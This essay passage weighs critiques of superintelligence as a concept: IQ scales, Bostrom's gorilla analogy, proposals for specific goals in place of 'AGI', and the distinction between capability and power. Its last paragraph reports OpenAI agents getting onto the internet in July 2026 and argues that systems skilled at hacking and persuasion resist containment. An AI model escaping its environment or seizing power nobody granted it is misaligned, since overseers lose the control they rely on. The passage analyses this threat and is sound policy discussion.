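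An IQ score ranks a person within a group. The scale has no zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone with an IQ of 70. Brock compares this to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Equal steps on that scale are not equal differences in hardness. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

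The objection that intelligence isn't a quantity is serious for Chalmers's AI++ and AI Futures's ASI, which both depend on comparing the sizes of gaps in ability. It matters little for Bostrom's general definition, which compares performance in each domain, because speed, cost and error rates are quantities even if intelligence isn't. If a system designs a bridge in one day and the best engineers need a hundred days for an equally good design, we can say its lead is large without assigning it an amount of intelligence.

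Defenders of the broad concept can also reply that very large differences can be recognized without an exact scale. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *My Childhood Role Model* that the range from "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny compared with the gap in brain design between any human and a chimpanzee. On his view, people exaggerate the small differences between humans and underestimate how far a machine might surpass them.

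*The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026) responds to an interview in which Bostrom compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. Brock objects that the comparison conveys helplessness without explaining which abilities would give a machine power over people who opposed it. This is fair criticism of a short interview, but less fair to Bostrom's book, which lists six such abilities, including hacking and social manipulation. Bostrom's defenders still need to explain how success at those tasks would overcome organized resistance.

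### Many goals instead of one

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues doubt that AI research should have a single overarching goal such as AGI. They think the term creates an illusion of agreement, hides political choices behind technical language and excludes many of the people AI will affect. They list eight meanings of "generality", including success at many known tasks and the ability to learn new ones. Researchers who promise a "general" system can put off deciding which of these meanings is worth pursuing.

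They recommend many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. They also consider the objection that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems. They concede that some definitions help, but they think that wanting one unifying goal conflicts with pursuing many specific ones, and that the word "AGI" is now too hyped for careful wording to fix.

Helen Toner (2026), who works on AI policy, also prefers more specific terms. If people expect a particular development, such as AI that fully automates AI research, to change everything, she advises them to name it and explain why it would have that effect.

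These are good reasons for a company not to make "superintelligence" its mission, but weaker reasons to abandon the concept. Epidemiologists need a definition of a pandemic even though nobody is trying to cause one. A broad word is also useful to someone who fears a system that outperforms people at almost everything, because a list of specific milestones might leave out the ability that turns out to be dangerous.

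### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think debates about superintelligence focus on the wrong property. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they complain that "slippery concepts" such as intelligence have made it harder to reason about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks, from power, the ability to change the environment. For example, proving theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that people may or may not grant. Narayanan and Kapoor believe people can keep AI as a tool under human oversight however capable it becomes.

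The distinction between capability and power explains why the word "can" causes so much trouble in the British bill. A brilliant system on an isolated computer has capability without power. A laboratory test would mostly measure capability, so officials would also need to know what the system's operators had connected it to.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

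A better reply is that a capable system may obtain power nobody gave it. Bostrom's argument relies on this possibility, and the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet in July 2026 obtained such power on a small scale. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI designed the environment poorly and should build a more secure one. But a system is harder to contain the better it is at hacking and persuasion, so anyone who wanted to limit its power would still need to consider its capabilities.
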